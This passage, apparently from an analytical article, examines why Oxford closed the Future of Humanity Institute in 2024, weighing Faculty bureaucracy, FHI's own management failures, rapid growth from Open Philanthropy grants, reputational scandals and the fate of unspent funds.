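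The university suspended Bostrom and investigated him. While suspended, he could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI. Ough was told that the university also refused to discuss the institute's future with the remaining staff, because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

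In late 2023, the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed his computer back. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

### Emails, hiring rules and a lost grant

FHI's administrators jokingly measured work in "Oxfords", each equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was how many it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account, or about 15 hours of work at three minutes an email. The funder and the university had already approved the grant, so the delay came in the last step, moving the money into an account within the Faculty.

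Hiring was also difficult. FHI had to use the university's pay scales, even for people who could have earned far more elsewhere, such as an administrator with a Yale law degree. Sandberg says the rules made it impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background, and that this sometimes prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. A former staff member told Ough that FHI once lost a recruit because the Faculty moved so slowly.

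The most serious example concerns a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, which FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led during the first wave. Its website reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to expand the project to produce longer-range forecasts for the whole world that could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened because accepting the money through the university proved too difficult. Part of the difficulty was that the project would have hired software engineers from outside.

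Kulveit told Ough that academic grant processing was too slow for a crisis, and worried that it would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied. Nobody can know how much the forecasts would have helped, but the case shows that FHI sometimes could not use money even when a donor was willing to give it.

### The case against the Faculty

FHI's supporters mostly blame the Faculty. Sandberg describes the final years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Bostrom told Ough that new rules and procedures seemed intended to slow the institute down. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the restrictions were meant to stifle FHI's work.

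Some of the evidence fits this view. Many universities limited hiring in 2020 because of the pandemic, but that would not explain a freeze on fundraising, or restrictions that still applied in 2022. FHI also discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics, which would have relieved the philosophers of the burden. The move never happened, and FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it.

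However, this is a suspicion, and no public document shows what the Faculty intended. Much of the friction could have arisen without hostility. A department that mostly replaces one philosophy lecturer with another has little reason to develop fast procedures for hiring engineers. The two groups also valued different kinds of research, and an academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have much regard for FHI.

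Several former staff said relations had worsened when a new Faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. Open Philanthropy also made its largest awards to the institute in 2018, so the effect of the new chair is hard to separate from the effect of rapid growth.

### FHI's own mistakes

Other insiders think FHI was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run it in the early 2010s, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", as Ough reports. Staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of its email system and by travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly charges.

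These were small offences, but each one made work for somebody in the Faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that when he arrived, FHI regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the administrator once a month, and they found a way to do nearly everything FHI wanted. Sometimes FHI only had to follow a process it had been ignoring. His account suggests the relationship was repairable at that time, although it may not have been by 2020.

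Cotton-Barratt's letter is stronger evidence because he wrote it in 2021, before anyone knew the institute would close. He showed it to Ough, who describes it as gentle in tone but serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university.

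Cotton-Barratt sent the letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI staff and some of the institute's allies. It later reached the Faculty, though not through him. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it had "set us back administratively by about a year".

Sandberg largely agrees with the criticism, even though his report blames the Faculty for the suffocation. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", and that it sometimes misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. He also thinks it failed to replace its informal structure as it grew. Carla Cremer, the former research scholar, was harsher, telling Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden signs that something was wrong, and that his stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political environment.

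Open Philanthropy (2017) had seen part of this problem. It was concerned about how little guidance junior researchers received, which is close to Cotton-Barratt's complaints about delegation and communication. But weak supervision alone would not have closed FHI. FHI's neglect of the Faculty was more damaging, and Open Philanthropy's published reservations did not mention it.

When FHI's staff listed threats to the institute in 2019, many suggested some form of trouble with the university's administration, including a hiring freeze. They did this at least several months before the actual freeze, but after Open Philanthropy had announced an award that depended on hiring.

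### Growth and the 2018 awards

Another explanation is that FHI became too big for the Faculty that housed it. Ough writes that by the end of its expansion, FHI was larger than the Faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The Faculty had to handle the recruitment, contract and additional accounts for every new post, while FHI did the research and got most of the credit.

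If this is right, the 2018 awards helped cause the freeze. They paid for much of the growth, and FHI had a reason to fill posts quickly because part of the money depended on hiring. The timing fits, since staff numbers peaked just before the pandemic and the restrictions began later in 2020. This would also help explain why the freeze covered fundraising, since more money would have meant more people to administer.

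But size cannot explain everything, because the restrictions continued after FHI had shrunk to its 2017 level by June 2022. By then GovAI had left and the Research Scholars Programme had lost its leader, so the Faculty had far less to manage than in 2020. Growth probably started the conflict, or at least made it much worse, and distrust then kept it going. Spending more on administrators might have solved some of the problem if FHI and the Faculty had agreed to it early on.

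### Reputation

The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have caused it, though it is the best-known embarrassment of FHI's last years. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in late 2022 also came too late to be the cause. Bankman-Fried was a major supporter of effective altruism, and FHI staff had been visiting the Bahamas, where he was planning large donations for work on the long-term future.

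These scandals could still have affected the final decision. The student newspaper Cherwell mentions both in its report on the closure, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, and quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who called FHI's work a "noxious ideology". However, the article offers no evidence that the scandals led to the closure. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email played any part, and that it said no.

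For much of 2023, the suspension kept FHI's director from helping to make the rescue plan the institute urgently needed. The scandals also gave other parts of Oxford a reason not to take FHI in.

### What Oxford said

Oxford told Ough in a statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised FHI's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. In the version it gave to Cherwell, Oxford called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. It gave no specific reason in either version.

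Bostrom says the university told him privately that it closed FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this. The explanation fits the argument about growth, and Sandberg also mentions the Faculty's limited capacity, but it is less convincing for 2024, when FHI was small. According to Ough, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty within four months of the closure, and the lab promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. The lab may have needed much less administration than FHI, but the announcement suggests that the Faculty had not lost interest in the subject.

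FHI might have survived by leaving Oxford, as GovAI did. Senior staff discussed this, along with joining one of the colleges or appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) began in 2018, belonged to the same Faculty as FHI and studied some of the same questions, including existential risk and the ethics of the distant future. It also received money from Open Philanthropy and had close ties to effective altruism. Ough cites it as a comparable group that survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, and describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

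The publications of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) support that description. GPI lists dozens of papers in established philosophy and economics journals, and its training programme placed economists at universities such as Stanford and MIT. The Faculty knew how to value this kind of work. GPI's survival past April 2024 therefore fits better with the idea that FHI's management and style of research caused the trouble than with the idea that the Faculty would not tolerate research on these subjects or Open Philanthropy's money.

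GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. It gave no reason on its website. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* records a grant of £2,391,333 over four years, awarded in June 2021. That funding would have run out at about the time GPI closed, so a lack of new money is a possible cause, but nothing public confirms it. GPI lasted seven years and FHI nineteen, so GPI's approach was not clearly better for surviving at Oxford.

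### The unspent money

Sandberg blames the large unspent part of the 2018 grant on both the Faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and the freezes that followed. His account implies that FHI was already struggling to spend the money before 2020.

Sandberg does not say how much money was unspent, and "unspent" could mean money that Open Philanthropy never paid out or money that it had committed but FHI could not use. He describes the grant by its maximum, part of which was still conditional on hiring when Open Philanthropy last revised its notice in January 2021. If FHI never met that condition, Open Philanthropy never paid out between a quarter and a third of the maximum. The rest of the unspent money would be committed funds that FHI could not use, which might be a small sum or several million pounds.

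After the closure, some people claimed online that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. They seem to have inferred this from Sandberg's remark, and the figure is probably too high. Open Philanthropy had committed at most about £10 million of the 2018 awards by then, and may not have paid all of it. To hold £10 million, FHI would have needed to receive nearly all the committed money and save most of it while employing about 40 people. Its reserves and the grants it received in 2020 could have covered some of the shortfall, but not easily all of it.

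It is also unclear what happened to the remainder. Oxford may have returned it, spent it on FHI's last salaries, or kept it for related research with the donor's agreement. Some of the money's original purposes no longer applied, since GovAI had left and FHI could no longer recruit scholars freely. Open Philanthropy's notice doesn't mention a refund, but it was last revised three years before the closure. Good Ventures' US tax filings could help show how much it paid, because American foundations have to list their grants. Oxford is subject to freedom-of-information law, so a request might establish the final balance.

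Whatever the exact sum, a lack of money did not cause FHI to close. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had worried that more funding would bring diminishing returns, but FHI ultimately could not spend part of its larger budget.

### How Open Philanthropy responded

At some point FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to give the institute more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. FHI had reason to try this, since a donor of this size could expect a hearing. But the request bypassed the Faculty, and Oxford may have felt that a donor was trying to influence how it governed itself.

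Open Philanthropy also kept giving, making a grant through the university in 2021 for early-career programmes. The grant is surprising because FHI was not supposed to raise funds or take on new scholars at the time. Oxford may have allowed an exception, or the money may have been mainly for scholars and students already there. Open Philanthropy may also have expected the restrictions to end soon. Cotton-Barratt left that year, and it is unclear how much of the grant FHI spent.

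Open Philanthropy paid the $400,000 for administrative costs through Effective Ventures instead. FHI badly needed administrative help, and an outside charity could pay for some of it without hundreds of emails. Open Philanthropy did not explain the choice, but it looks like an attempt to work around the Faculty.

Effective Ventures could pay for services or office space, but it could not appoint anyone to a post at Oxford or renew a university contract. FHI depended on the Faculty for both.
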